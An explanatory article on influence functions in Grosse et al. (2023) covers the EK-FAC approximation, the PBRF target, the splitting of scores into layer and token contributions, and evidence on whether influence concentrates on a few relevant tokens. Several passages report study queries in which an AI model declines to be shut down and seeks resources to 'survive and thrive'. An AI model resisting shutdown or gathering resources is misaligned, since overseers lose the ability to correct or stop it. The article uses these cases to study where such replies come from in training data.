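# How the influence of training data is spread over the tokens of a document: Grosse et al. (2023) and later tests

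## What influence functions measure, and what the 2023 study did

Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one item of its training data counted for more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to check whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. For language models, they are one form of training data attribution, which scores training items by their contribution to a model's behaviour. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work had about 300 million.

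The study scored passages of training text by how much they contributed to a particular answer, and divided each score among the passage's tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts. In heatmaps of these token scores, the colour is often concentrated in one phrase or sentence of a long passage, and a common summary is that influence concentrates on a few relevant tokens.

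That summary claims both that most of a passage's influence comes from a small share of its tokens and that those tokens are the ones a reader would connect with the answer. Either claim could be true without the other. A passage's whole score might come from a comma, or it might be spread evenly over a paragraph that is entirely on topic. Grosse and colleagues were more careful than the summary. They wrote that their heatmaps help to "identify when the update comes from only a small part" of a sequence, which leaves open how often that happens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They found the causal evidence within a training document to be "highly localized" in models that they had fine-tuned on invented facts.

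### The score and its unit

A training sequence is a stretch of training text that receives one influence score. In the 2023 study, each sequence is 512 tokens long. A query consists of a prompt and a completion, such as the study's "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". Influence functions are used to explain the probability that the model gives to the completion after the prompt, so in this example only the probability of the name counts. The influence of a training sequence on a query is an estimate of how much the completion's log-probability would change if the training data contained one more copy of that sequence.

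Retraining the model once for every sequence would measure this directly, but it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Influence functions instead estimate it from gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's weights (adjustable parameters), how fast some quantity changes as that weight changes.

The derivation starts from a model whose weights minimise the average training loss. The loss here is cross-entropy: minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, summed over the sequence. At the minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now let a sequence *z* count for slightly more, by an amount ε. Its gradient upsets the balance, and the minimum shifts to the point where the curvature of the average loss produces an equal and opposite gradient. To first order that shift is −ε**H**⁻¹∇L(*z*), where **H** is the Hessian, the matrix of second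 derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the completion's log-probability turns a change in weights into a change in the answer. The version that Grosse and colleagues computed is:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\nabla f(\theta^s)^{\top}\,(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^s)$$

Here *f* is the log-probability of the completion, and θˢ is the weights at the end of training. **G** is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a substitute for **H** that treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights. λ is a damping constant and **I** is the identity matrix. Adding λ**I** to **G** guarantees that the resulting matrix has an inverse.

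Without the inverse curvature matrix in the middle, the formula would be a plain dot product, which measures whether a training step on the sequence moves the weights in a direction that also makes the completion more likely. The matrix shrinks the contribution of directions in which a small change to the weights would greatly change the model's predictions on its training data, and gives relatively more influence to directions in which those predictions would barely change.

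The formula gives a rate per unit of added weight, and one extra copy among *N* training sequences adds a weight of 1/*N*. Grosse and colleagues interpret each score as the effect of adding one copy. A score of 1 means that the log-probability of the whole completion rises by 1, which multiplies its probability by *e*, about 2.7. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise in probability of about 10%. A training sequence containing the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 for a query whose completion continues that speech, so one more copy would make the continuation about 1.6 times as probable. Removing a copy is estimated to change the log-probability by the same amount in the opposite direction.

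### Making the computation affordable

The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with billions of weights it is far too large to store or invert. The usual method had been LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that approximates the answer. It often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must start again for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which fits an approximation of **G** once per model and reuses it for all queries. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, ignoring any curvature that links one layer to another. Within a layer, it builds the matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along each direction. Treating the layers as independent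 also lets a score be split into one part per layer, and then into parts per token.

Grosse (2023), in a December talk titled *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, recalled that his team had first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline, too fast to be accurate. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, later tested the effect of its approximations on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They found that closer approximations of the curvature consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the lost accuracy came from wrong scaling in K-FAC, EK-FAC's predecessor. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction addresses this scaling.

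*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which Grosse co-wrote, describes EK-FAC scores as only modestly correlated with the results of retraining. It uses EK-FAC as the starting point for a more exact solver and reports rank correlations of around 0.5 in many settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses EK-FAC, as a practical compromise between computation and accuracy.

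### Models, data and queries

The study covered four transformer language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Model size mattered because most of the behaviour of interest does not appear in smaller models, as Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* explains.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. They held the weights of the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, fixed. Attention still affects every gradient because the MLP layers act on its output, but the calculation leaves out learning in the attention weights themselves. The researchers expected to miss some patterns of influence this way. They defended the choice by noting that MLP weights make up most of a transformer's parameters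 and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there.

All four models had only been pretrained to predict text, but many of the queries came from conversations with a larger, fine-tuned early AI assistant. In the best-known example, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it declines. The scores for that query therefore indicate which pretraining text made the model able to give such a reply, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it rather than another.

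Even with EK-FAC, scoring a sequence requires computing its gradient, and doing that for the entire pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. The team first tried filtering the corpus with TF-IDF, which ranks text by the distinctive words it shares with the query, and kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query. This biased the results towards word overlap. The bias complicates any claim about relevant tokens, because the filter makes it likely that a selected passage will contain words from the query that can show high influence.

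For most experiments, the team searched unfiltered text instead. They compressed the query side of the formula so that many queries fitted in memory at once, then computed each training gradient once for the whole batch. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the filter found. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. That is only a fraction of the corpus, and the rest probably contains sequences with higher scores than the printed ones.

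### What the scores approximate

The derivation above assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Large neural networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Earlier tests had shown that influence scores often fail to predict the effect of removing an example and retraining the network.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divided this mismatch into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which arise because the formula is a linear approximation and the solver is inexact. The other three arise because the formula estimates something different from the result of retraining. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished weights. The formula also includes damping, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones.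 And when a model has not converged, further training changes it for reasons unrelated to the removed example. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch across tasks from regression to a small language model.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the weights respond to the following objective as ε moves away from zero:

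$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises departures from the finished model's predictions *h* on its training data; *D* is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss. With cross-entropy, this amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions. The second term gives the sequence *z* its extra weight, and the third keeps the model's weights near their final values. When ε is zero, the final weights are optimal by construction, so the derivation no longer requires the model to have converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for this objective.

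The difference between the two targets is large in practice. Bae and colleagues removed single training images from networks that classify handwritten digits and correlated the influence estimates with the actual change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
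| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a reading of the retraining columns that is more favourable to influence functions. Two training runs on identical data give different models, and removing one example shifts the range of possible outcomes too slightly for a single noisy retraining run to reveal. On this account, influence functions can predict the shift in the distribution reasonably well. On either reading, an influence score does not predict what one particular retrained model would do.

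Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF. On small regression and image-classification tasks, where they could optimise the PBRF accurately, they computed scores for 500 random training points for each of ten test points and correlated these scores with the PBRF. They then did a similar check on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, approximating the PBRF with many optimisation steps. EK-FAC came close to LiSSA's accuracy throughout and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than the plain dot product of gradients.

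EK-FAC's advantage over the dot product also shows in the text each method retrieves. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the team ranked 100,000 sequences with each method. The query's key terms appeared in 36 of the top 50 sequences under EK-FAC and in 10 of the top 50 under the dot product.

This check supports EK-FAC as a way of computing the PBRF, at least for a model of modest size. The study did not run the check on the three larger language models. For the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced the most striking heatmaps, it also had to simplify the curvature further within each layer. On the smallest model, that simplification slightly lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC.

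Agreement with the PBRF also does not show that the PBRF captures what happens in training, a question that Grosse and colleagues explicitly set aside. They expected the PBRF to miss changes in which several parts of a network reorganise together, because it describes a response so close to the final weights. Later training experiments provide some evidence. Grosse reported that fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3 had confirmed one prediction drawn from the influence scores, that a model which learns a relation in one order gains almost nothing in the reverse order. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models without selected data and found that highly ranked examples were relevant on average, though not always because they contained the property under study.

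The correlations in the 2023 check also concern whole sequences. A method could rank sequences correctly and still assign their influence to the wrong words, so the check does not directly support the heatmaps.

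## How one influence score is divided among layers and tokens

Grosse and colleagues rewrote the formula for a whole sequence's influence score as a sum, first over the layers of the network and then over the positions in the sequence. In their heatmaps, they coloured each token according to its part of the sum. Splitting the score this way requires no extra training and no second estimate of the curvature.

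### From one number to a table

Let **q** stand for −∇*f*, the gradient of the query's loss, and **r** for ∇L(*z*), the gradient of the training sequence's loss. Multiplying **q** by the inverse curvature matrix gives the preconditioned query gradient **v**, and the influence of the sequence is the dot product of **v** and **r**. Both vectors consist of one stretch per layer. Because EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, each layer's stretch of **v** comes from the query gradient in that layer alone. The influence is therefore a sum of separate products, one for each layer ℓ:

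$$\mathcal{I}(z)\approx\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{v}_{\ell}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\ell}$$

The token split follows from the way an MLP layer works. The layer applies the same weights at every position. If **W** is one of its weight matrices and **a**ₜ is the activation at position *t* (the vector of numbers that enters the layer there), the output at that position is **s**ₜ = **Wa**ₜ. A change to **W** alters the output at every position at once, and the chain rule of calculus adds up the effects on the loss:

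$$\nabla_{\mathbf{W}}\mathcal{L}(z)=\sum_{t}\boldsymbol{\delta}_{t}\,\mathbf{a}_{t}^{\top}$$

The error signal **δ**ₜ is the gradient of the sequence's loss with respect to the output **s**ₜ. *Backward Lens* (2024) describes it as the error factor that later layers project back. The outer product **δ**ₜ**a**ₜᵀ multiplies every entry of **δ**ₜ by every entry of **a**ₜ, so it has the same shape as **W**. It is the part of the weight update that comes from position *t*.

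Each layer's training gradient is therefore a sum over positions, and the influence becomes a double sum:

$$\mathcal{I}(z)\approx\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\mathbf{v}_{\ell}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}$$

This second step adds no approximation, because it uses only the chain rule and would work with any curvature matrix. It is also not limited to EK-FAC, and Yu and colleagues applied the same split to a range of gradient-based attribution methods, after rewriting those that do not normally work layer by layer.

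The terms of the double sum form a table with a row for each layer and a column for each token. For one sequence that influenced the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues grouped the layers into nine blocks, which gave a table of 9 × 512 = 4,608 entries. Each column sums to that token's tokenwise influence, which determines its colour in the heatmap. Each row sums to the contribution of a block of layers, and the whole table sums to the sequence's score. Anthropic reports that the layers contribute about equally when averaged over queries, although the influence for a particular query is often concentrated in certain layers.

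### Why some positions outweigh others

Within one layer, the entries of the preconditioned query gradient **v** can be arranged as a matrix **V** with the same shape as **W**. A position's entry in the table is then

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{t}^{\top}\,\mathbf{V}\,\mathbf{a}_{t}$$

**V** is the same at every position in the sequence, so all differences between tokens come from the error signal and the activation. Both have to match the query in combination.

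In the last MLP layer, each error signal depends only on the prediction of the next token, because no attention layer follows. As a toy example for this layer, suppose the vectors have two entries, **V** is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 0.1), and all signs are positive.

| Position | Error signal | Activation | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 1.80 | 93% |
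| 2 | (0.02, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.02 × 2 × 1 = 0.04 | 2% |
| 3 | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 | 5% |
| 4 | (0.9, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |

Position 2 has the same activation as position 1, but the model predicts the next token there almost perfectly, so the cross-entropy gradient is small. The error at position 3 is as large as at position 1, but its direction matters little for the query. Position 4 has the error signal of position 1 and the activation of position 3, but **V** has no term that links the two.

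The idea that influence needs both an error and a match is older than the heatmaps. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) showed that several attribution methods, including influence functions, score a whole training example by multiplying its similarity to the test example by a measure of how strongly each example's outputs affect its loss. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) gives the corresponding result for single tokens at the output layer. The gradient there is again an outer product, and its size is the error's size times the activation's, so a tiny error makes the gradient tiny however well the context fits.

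In a real model the vectors have far more than two entries, but **V** still has a simple structure. Before preconditioning, the query gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each query token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query. Grosse and colleagues found that replacing even the preconditioned matrix with a rank-32 approximation changed the influence scores negligibly. A rank-32 matrix is a sum of 32 outer products. Each product pairs one direction for the error signal with one direction for the activation, and a position whose error signal and activation match none of these pairs scores close to zero.

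This makes uneven scores unsurprising, but the algebra does not determine how uneven they will be, which can only be found by measuring real training text. A paragraph that repeats the queried fact in several ways could match the same pairs at many positions, which would spread its influence over many tokens. Weak partial matches at hundreds of positions could also add up to as much as one strong match.

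### Reading a heatmap

A token's colour shows the influence of the weight update at that position. Grosse and colleagues warned against reading it as the influence of the word printed there, because the update depends on the whole sequence. By the middle layers, attention has carried information from earlier tokens into the activation at position *t*. The error signal at *t* also depends on later text, because later predictions draw on position *t* through attention and their errors flow back to it.

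Grosse et al. (2023) were concerned about punctuation, for example. If a model's attention heads gather the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive a high score even though an earlier word made the difference. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on such tokens. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set the activations of chosen tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient, since accuracy collapsed without their activations and stayed high when only theirs were kept. The same was true in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in no layer of a Gemma model.

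In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) also found that punctuation and determiners such as "the" carry a surprising amount of context. Removing articles, commas and other minor words lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge and a test of long-text understanding. A bright comma in a heatmap may therefore represent the clause before it, but Chauhan and colleagues found such large differences between models that we can't tell how often this happened in Anthropic's models.

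A single bright position in a heatmap can hold information from many words, so a concentrated heatmap does not prove that only a few words of the passage mattered. A token that looks irrelevant may also hold relevant content, so the printed word is weak evidence of whether the content at that position is relevant.

A heatmap also shows influence one token before the token the model is learning to predict. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, and the weight update for that prediction begins at that earlier position. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model is learning to predict "George", the heatmap highlights "President". A reader who does not know this will attribute the influence to the wrong word, although the error is small when a whole phrase is highlighted.

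The signs of single tokens' scores are harder to interpret. Positive scores appear in red and negative ones in teal, but Grosse and colleagues wrote that they had learned little from which tokens were positive or negative. Negative scores also complicate statements about each token's share of the total. If three tokens score 1.8, −1.5 and 0.2, the total is 0.5, and the first token alone contributes 360% of it. A measure of concentration therefore has to use the scores' absolute values, so it doesn't describe how the sequence's net influence is divided.

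Some of the detail in token scores may be noise. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, computed EK-FAC token scores for Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model. The results sometimes changed when they repeated the computation with the same settings. They suspect the cause is the curvature estimate, which depends on outputs sampled at random from the model.

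The way researchers display the scores also makes influence look more concentrated. Yu and colleagues divide each token's score by the largest in its document before colouring it, so a document with very little influence can look as vivid as one with a lot. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, highlight only tokens that score at least 10% of the document's highest token score. This rule would highlight only position 1 in the toy example. It would also hide many small scores, even if they added up to more than the highlighted ones.

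### Scoring a token as something predicted

Grosse and colleagues also derived two token scores that come closer to measuring the effect of removing a given token. Almost every token in a training sequence is both a target the model learns to predict from the text before it and an input the model uses to predict the text after it. The two scores separate these roles.

Output-token influence concerns the token as something predicted. It measures how much more the sequence would raise the query's log-probability if the loss on that one token counted slightly more. Computing a separate gradient for each token would be expensive, but there is a shortcut. The method moves the weights a small distance α against the preconditioned query gradient, to θ′ = θ + α**G**⁻¹∇log *p*(query), and compares how well the model predicts the training token *y*ₜ from the preceding text *x*ₜ before and after the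 move:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\log p(y_t\mid x_t;\theta')-\log p(y_t\mid x_t;\theta)\Big)$$

A token scores high if a small change to the weights that makes the query's answer more likely also makes the token easier to predict. One forward pass gives the log-probabilities of all tokens in a sequence, so two passes, one with the original weights and one with the changed weights, are enough to score every token.

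The shortcut works because, in this approximation, swapping the query and the training text does not change the product of their gradients and the inverse curvature. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, built a full attribution method on the same reversal. They train one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, for ten steps each, and rank training passages by the absolute difference in their loss under the two copies. The ranking therefore does not separate passages that made the text more likely from those that made it less likely. For four test samples, they also retrained a small model without the top-ranked passages, which raised the loss on those samples more than removing the passages chosen by three other methods. This supports the reversal for whole passages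 but does not test the scores of single tokens.

Output-token influences, like the heatmap scores, add up to the sequence's score, apart from numerical error. The two methods divide this total differently because, in every layer before the last, error signals from the loss on one token reach many earlier positions. The heatmap score for a position sums the contributions of all the error signals that reach it, while output-token influence sums the contributions of one prediction's error signals across all positions.

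Suppose that in the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen", the loss on "hydrogen" contributes 0.3 through the position of "Water" and 0.9 through the position of "of" (these numbers are invented). The simple heatmap adds 0.3 to the score of "Water" and 0.9 to the score of "of", while output-token influence assigns all 1.2 to "hydrogen". In the study's example for the water query, the simple heatmap highlights "of", but "hydrogen" has the highest output-token influence.

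Kreer and colleagues split the scores by the tokens of the query as well as those of the training text. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained model's and record the loss on every token under each set. Two tokens are strongly linked if their losses rise and fall together. In Pythia-2.8B, the method links "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". Because it uses each token's own loss, it is closer to output-token influence than to the heatmap score, and Kreer and colleagues argue that the signs of its scores have a clear meaning. Most of their language experiments varied only the attention weights, which the 2023 study had held fixed, so agreement or disagreement between the two sets of scores would be hard to interpret.

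### Scoring a token as something read

Input-token influence concerns a token's role as context for later predictions. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no satisfying definition of erasing a token, so they used its embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. The score measures how the sequence's influence on the query would change if that vector were slightly longer.

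The computation uses the same two sets of weights. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients, measures how sensitive the log-probability of the whole sequence is to the length of each token's embedding. A second backward pass does the same with the weights θ′. The score for each token is the difference between the two sensitivities, divided by α. If it is positive, a longer embedding for that token would make training on the sequence help the query more. Unlike the other two kinds of score, input-token influences need not add up to the influence of the sequence.

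Deleting a word from the training text and training the model again would remove the word both as a prediction target and as context, and would join the text on either side of it. None of the three scores measures the effect of doing this. The heatmap score shows where in the unaltered text the update arises. Output-token influence changes how much the model learns from predicting the word, but leaves the word as context for all later predictions. Input-token influence weakens the word as context, but the model still learns to predict it, and its position in the sequence remains. This score is also only a slope measured at the embedding's normal length, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when the embedding is zero. Even then, the model would still receive an input at that position, and an unfamiliar one. All three scores share the sequence score's limits as a prediction of retraining.

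Grosse and colleagues used the simple heatmap score for most of their figures. They considered it useful for roughly locating influential sentences or paragraphs, and suggested using the input-token and output-token scores to identify exact tokens.

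## What the study found about where influence sits

Grosse and colleagues examined how influence is distributed over training sequences, the layers of the network, and the tokens within a sequence. They published summary figures for sequences and layers, but for tokens they published only heatmaps of selected passages, with no average. When Anthropic wrote that "a small fraction of training data makes up most of the influence", it was referring to whole sequences, so the statement is not evidence that influence is concentrated within a sequence.

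### Sequences and layers

Influence is very unevenly distributed over sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the sequences that Grosse and colleagues scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. They called this a very crude measure because it leaves out negative scores. If many weak scores are noise, the positive and negative ones would largely cancel out, so counting only the positive ones exaggerates what the weak sequences contribute. They therefore suspected that influence is more concentrated than these percentages suggest.

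Grosse et al. (2023) examined the top 500 influence scores from a scan of over 5 million sequences in the 52-billion-parameter model. For most queries, the scores roughly followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of eight queries. For the shutdown query, the fitted curve has such a heavy tail that its standard deviation is infinite.

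Still, no answer came from only a handful of sequences. One per cent of 5 million sequences is 50,000, and even the highest scores were small compared with the information in a whole completion. In his talk, Grosse said the result fell between two possibilities the team had considered beforehand: that a few memorised examples would dominate, or that every example would contribute a little.

Grosse et al. (2023) divided the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model into nine blocks and examined the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries. On average, each block contributed nearly the same amount of influence, but the distribution varied with the type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. For role-playing queries, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some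 in the lower and upper ones.

Different kinds of text also score highest in different layers. Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for a query and ranked them again, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the network. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", a passage about that index ranked first in both the lower and upper layers. The top result in the middle layers was an overview of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, that never names the index.

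In another query, the assistant says it wants to gain resources "in order to survive and thrive". An influential text in the upper layers was a business text about organisations that "survive and thrive", while one in the middle layers was an essay arguing that a machine with a goal would resist being switched off.

The sequences found through the middle layers also tended to have less sparse token scores. The study makes few comparisons of how concentrated influence is within sequences, and it gives no numbers for this one. One possible explanation is that a shared theme can run through a whole passage, while a repeated phrase takes up only a few positions.

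### Few tokens

The heatmaps for the smallest model (810 million parameters) best fit the description of influence as concentrated on "a few tokens". In one query, the assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules and warns of "a race to the bottom". The passage shown for the smallest model is an online comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain the same phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage discusses how to design an AI agent's objectives.

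In another query, the assistant invents a career for Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, in which he makes the rock band Nickelback the official government band. In the study's example for the smallest model, a post about remixing a Nickelback song, the influence is highly concentrated on the tokens the post shares with the query. All of that model's 50 most influential sequences contain keywords from the query. The largest model's top 50 include political satire, fake news and parodies, such as a comic account of Scottish villages setting up border controls after Brexit.

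The shutdown query shows the same change. The smallest model's top ten sequences cover subjects such as the Anglican Church in colonial America and Israeli coalition politics, and most of their influence typically comes from phrases they share with the assistant's reply, like "continue existing" and "as long as". The largest model's top two are a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

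Using their own sampling method, Kreer and colleagues also found that shared tokens account for much of the influence in small models. In one passage, the word "to" contributed most of the influence.

As models grow, the link between passage and query becomes more thematic. Grosse and colleagues did not report measuring whether influence also spreads over more tokens, though it would be natural if it did. The printed passages are not a fair sample, because they come from the top of a ranking of millions and, for some queries, the team showed the second, third or fourth passage because it was more interesting. For an arithmetic query on the smallest model, they skipped five passages that merely repeated tokens such as "add".

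### The sparsity filter

The team also removed the most concentrated sequences from most of its examples. They had noticed that sequences whose influence rested on extremely few tokens often appeared irrelevant to the query. To identify them, they calculated a sparsity ratio from the tokenwise influences *a*ₜ:

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_2}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

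They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3. If *n* tokens have equal scores and all the others have zero, the ratio is 1/√*n*:

| Tokens that share the influence equally | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|
| 512 (the whole sequence) | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The threshold therefore lies between two and three tokens with equal scores. A sequence fails if a single token has slightly more than two-thirds of the total, counting all scores as positive, but passes if one token has 60% and the other 511 share the rest. The filter removes only the most extreme cases. A passage would still pass easily if all its influence were spread evenly over the five words "a race to the bottom".

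An appendix lists the six highest-scoring sequences for several queries, including those that fail the filter. The main figures normally show the highest-scoring sequence that passes, so comparing its score with those in the appendix gives a minimum number of failures. For the 810-million-parameter model, at least one of the top six sequences failed for the query about the modules' deal, at least three failed for a query about computer code, and all six failed for the inflation query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence passed for the deal and inflation queries, and only the first failed for the code query. On these three queries, extreme concentration was more common at the top of the smaller model's rankings.

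Grosse and colleagues left open whether the very sparse sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. Some scores in the appendix are hard to believe. For a question about a babysitter's pay, the smallest model's top-scoring sequence is a passage about German politics. Its score of 9.924 would mean that one more copy of the passage makes the answer about 20,000 times as probable. Most of the other top sequences for this query are program code, and the hired reviewers saw no connection to the question in five of the six.

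But real influence could also look very sparse, since one position can hold information from a whole clause. If the filter removed real influence, the printed heatmaps make influence look less concentrated than it is. If it removed errors, extreme concentration is a reason to distrust a score. In either case, the sequences with the fewest influential tokens often seemed the least relevant, which fits poorly with the claim that influence concentrates on a few relevant tokens.

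A sequence can pass the filter and still be irrelevant. For the smallest model, one of the top passages for a query about making paperclips is mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

### Relevant tokens

Whether the highlighted tokens are relevant depends partly on which token score is used. Grosse and colleagues compared their standard heatmap with the input-token and output-token scores for two queries on the largest model:

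| Query | Standard heatmap | Input-token score | Output-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" | "of" | "water" | "hydrogen" |
| The assistant declines to be shut down | "he", "well" | no example named | "monster", "anything to drink" |

The passage for the water query does contain the relevant content, in a sentence almost identical to the query. The standard heatmap marks the position before the predicted token, so it coloured the token just before the relevant one.

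The shutdown example is less clear. Its passage is the story of the man in the desert, who faces a snake and has nothing to drink. "Monster" and "anything to drink" fit the theme of survival better than "he" and "well" do, but only if the reader already accepts that theme as the link. Two examples that the researchers judged by eye cannot show how often the alternative scores pick out better words.

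The team had crowdworkers describe the top six passages for each of seven queries on three of the models and explain how each passage related to the query. The workers found a majority relevant. However, their instructions said that the passages may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle, which encouraged them to find connections. For the query about the first US president on the largest model, one worker could link an article about *Doctor Who* to the query only through the word "first". Only two of the six passages for that query stated that George Washington was the first president. The workers' answers also provide little evidence about individual tokens, since the task was to relate whole passages to the query.

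A training sequence can be relevant to a query without sharing words with it, at least in large models. The team translated the shutdown and water queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English sequences that had scored highest for the original queries. In the smallest model, these sequences had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. In the largest model, according to Grosse, influence was as strong across languages as within English. In such cases, a reader can't check a heatmap by looking for words from the query.

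### Edited training text

The study came closest to a causal test of single phrases in its experiments with edited text. Grosse and colleagues wrote short training sequences, changed one part at a time, and calculated the influence of each version, without retraining a model on any of them. The main query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", in which only "Zorald Pfaff" counts as the completion. They invented the country and the president so that the model would have to learn a new association. Real facts gave similar patterns.

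| Change to the training sentence | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|
| Reword it, keeping the meaning and leaving the name after the description | stays high |
| Remove the name | falls to near zero |
| Change the meaning | falls |
| Put the name before the description | falls significantly |
| Put the name first and remove the description | no further fall |

When the name comes last, removing it leaves almost no influence, and changing the relation reduces the influence. The influence therefore comes from the combination of name and relation, which a heatmap that gives each token its own share cannot fully show. When the name comes first, the sentence states the same fact in the same relevant words, but the remaining influence comes from the name alone. According to the scores, the model learns to produce the string "Zorald Pfaff" without learning whom it describes. A second invented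 fact, that "gleem" is composed of "hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same results.

To be influential, a sequence must therefore have the relevant words in the right order, with the context before the words that the model must learn to predict. The team first noticed this in real training data, where the most influential sequences for the query about George Washington consistently mentioned the first presidency before his name.

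Translation shows the same effect in longer text. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential sequences had English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Reversing the order reduced the influence of these sequences by at least a factor of ten, according to the study. The printed example, which the team adapted from one of these sequences, shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence could come from the Mandarin itself.

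Grosse and colleagues suggested a mechanism in which a model processes earlier words starting in its lower layers, but forms its detailed predictions in its upper layers. In "George Washington was the first President", the name comes first, so training on the sentence affects how the lower layers represent it. Answering the query requires the upper layers to produce the name. The lower and upper layers do not share weights, so a change to one does not carry over to the other. The researchers stressed that full training might still lead a model to generalise across word orders.

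Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) later confirmed the prediction about order in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning models on facts about fictitious celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. When a prompt reversed the order, the models were no more likely to give the correct answer than a random one.

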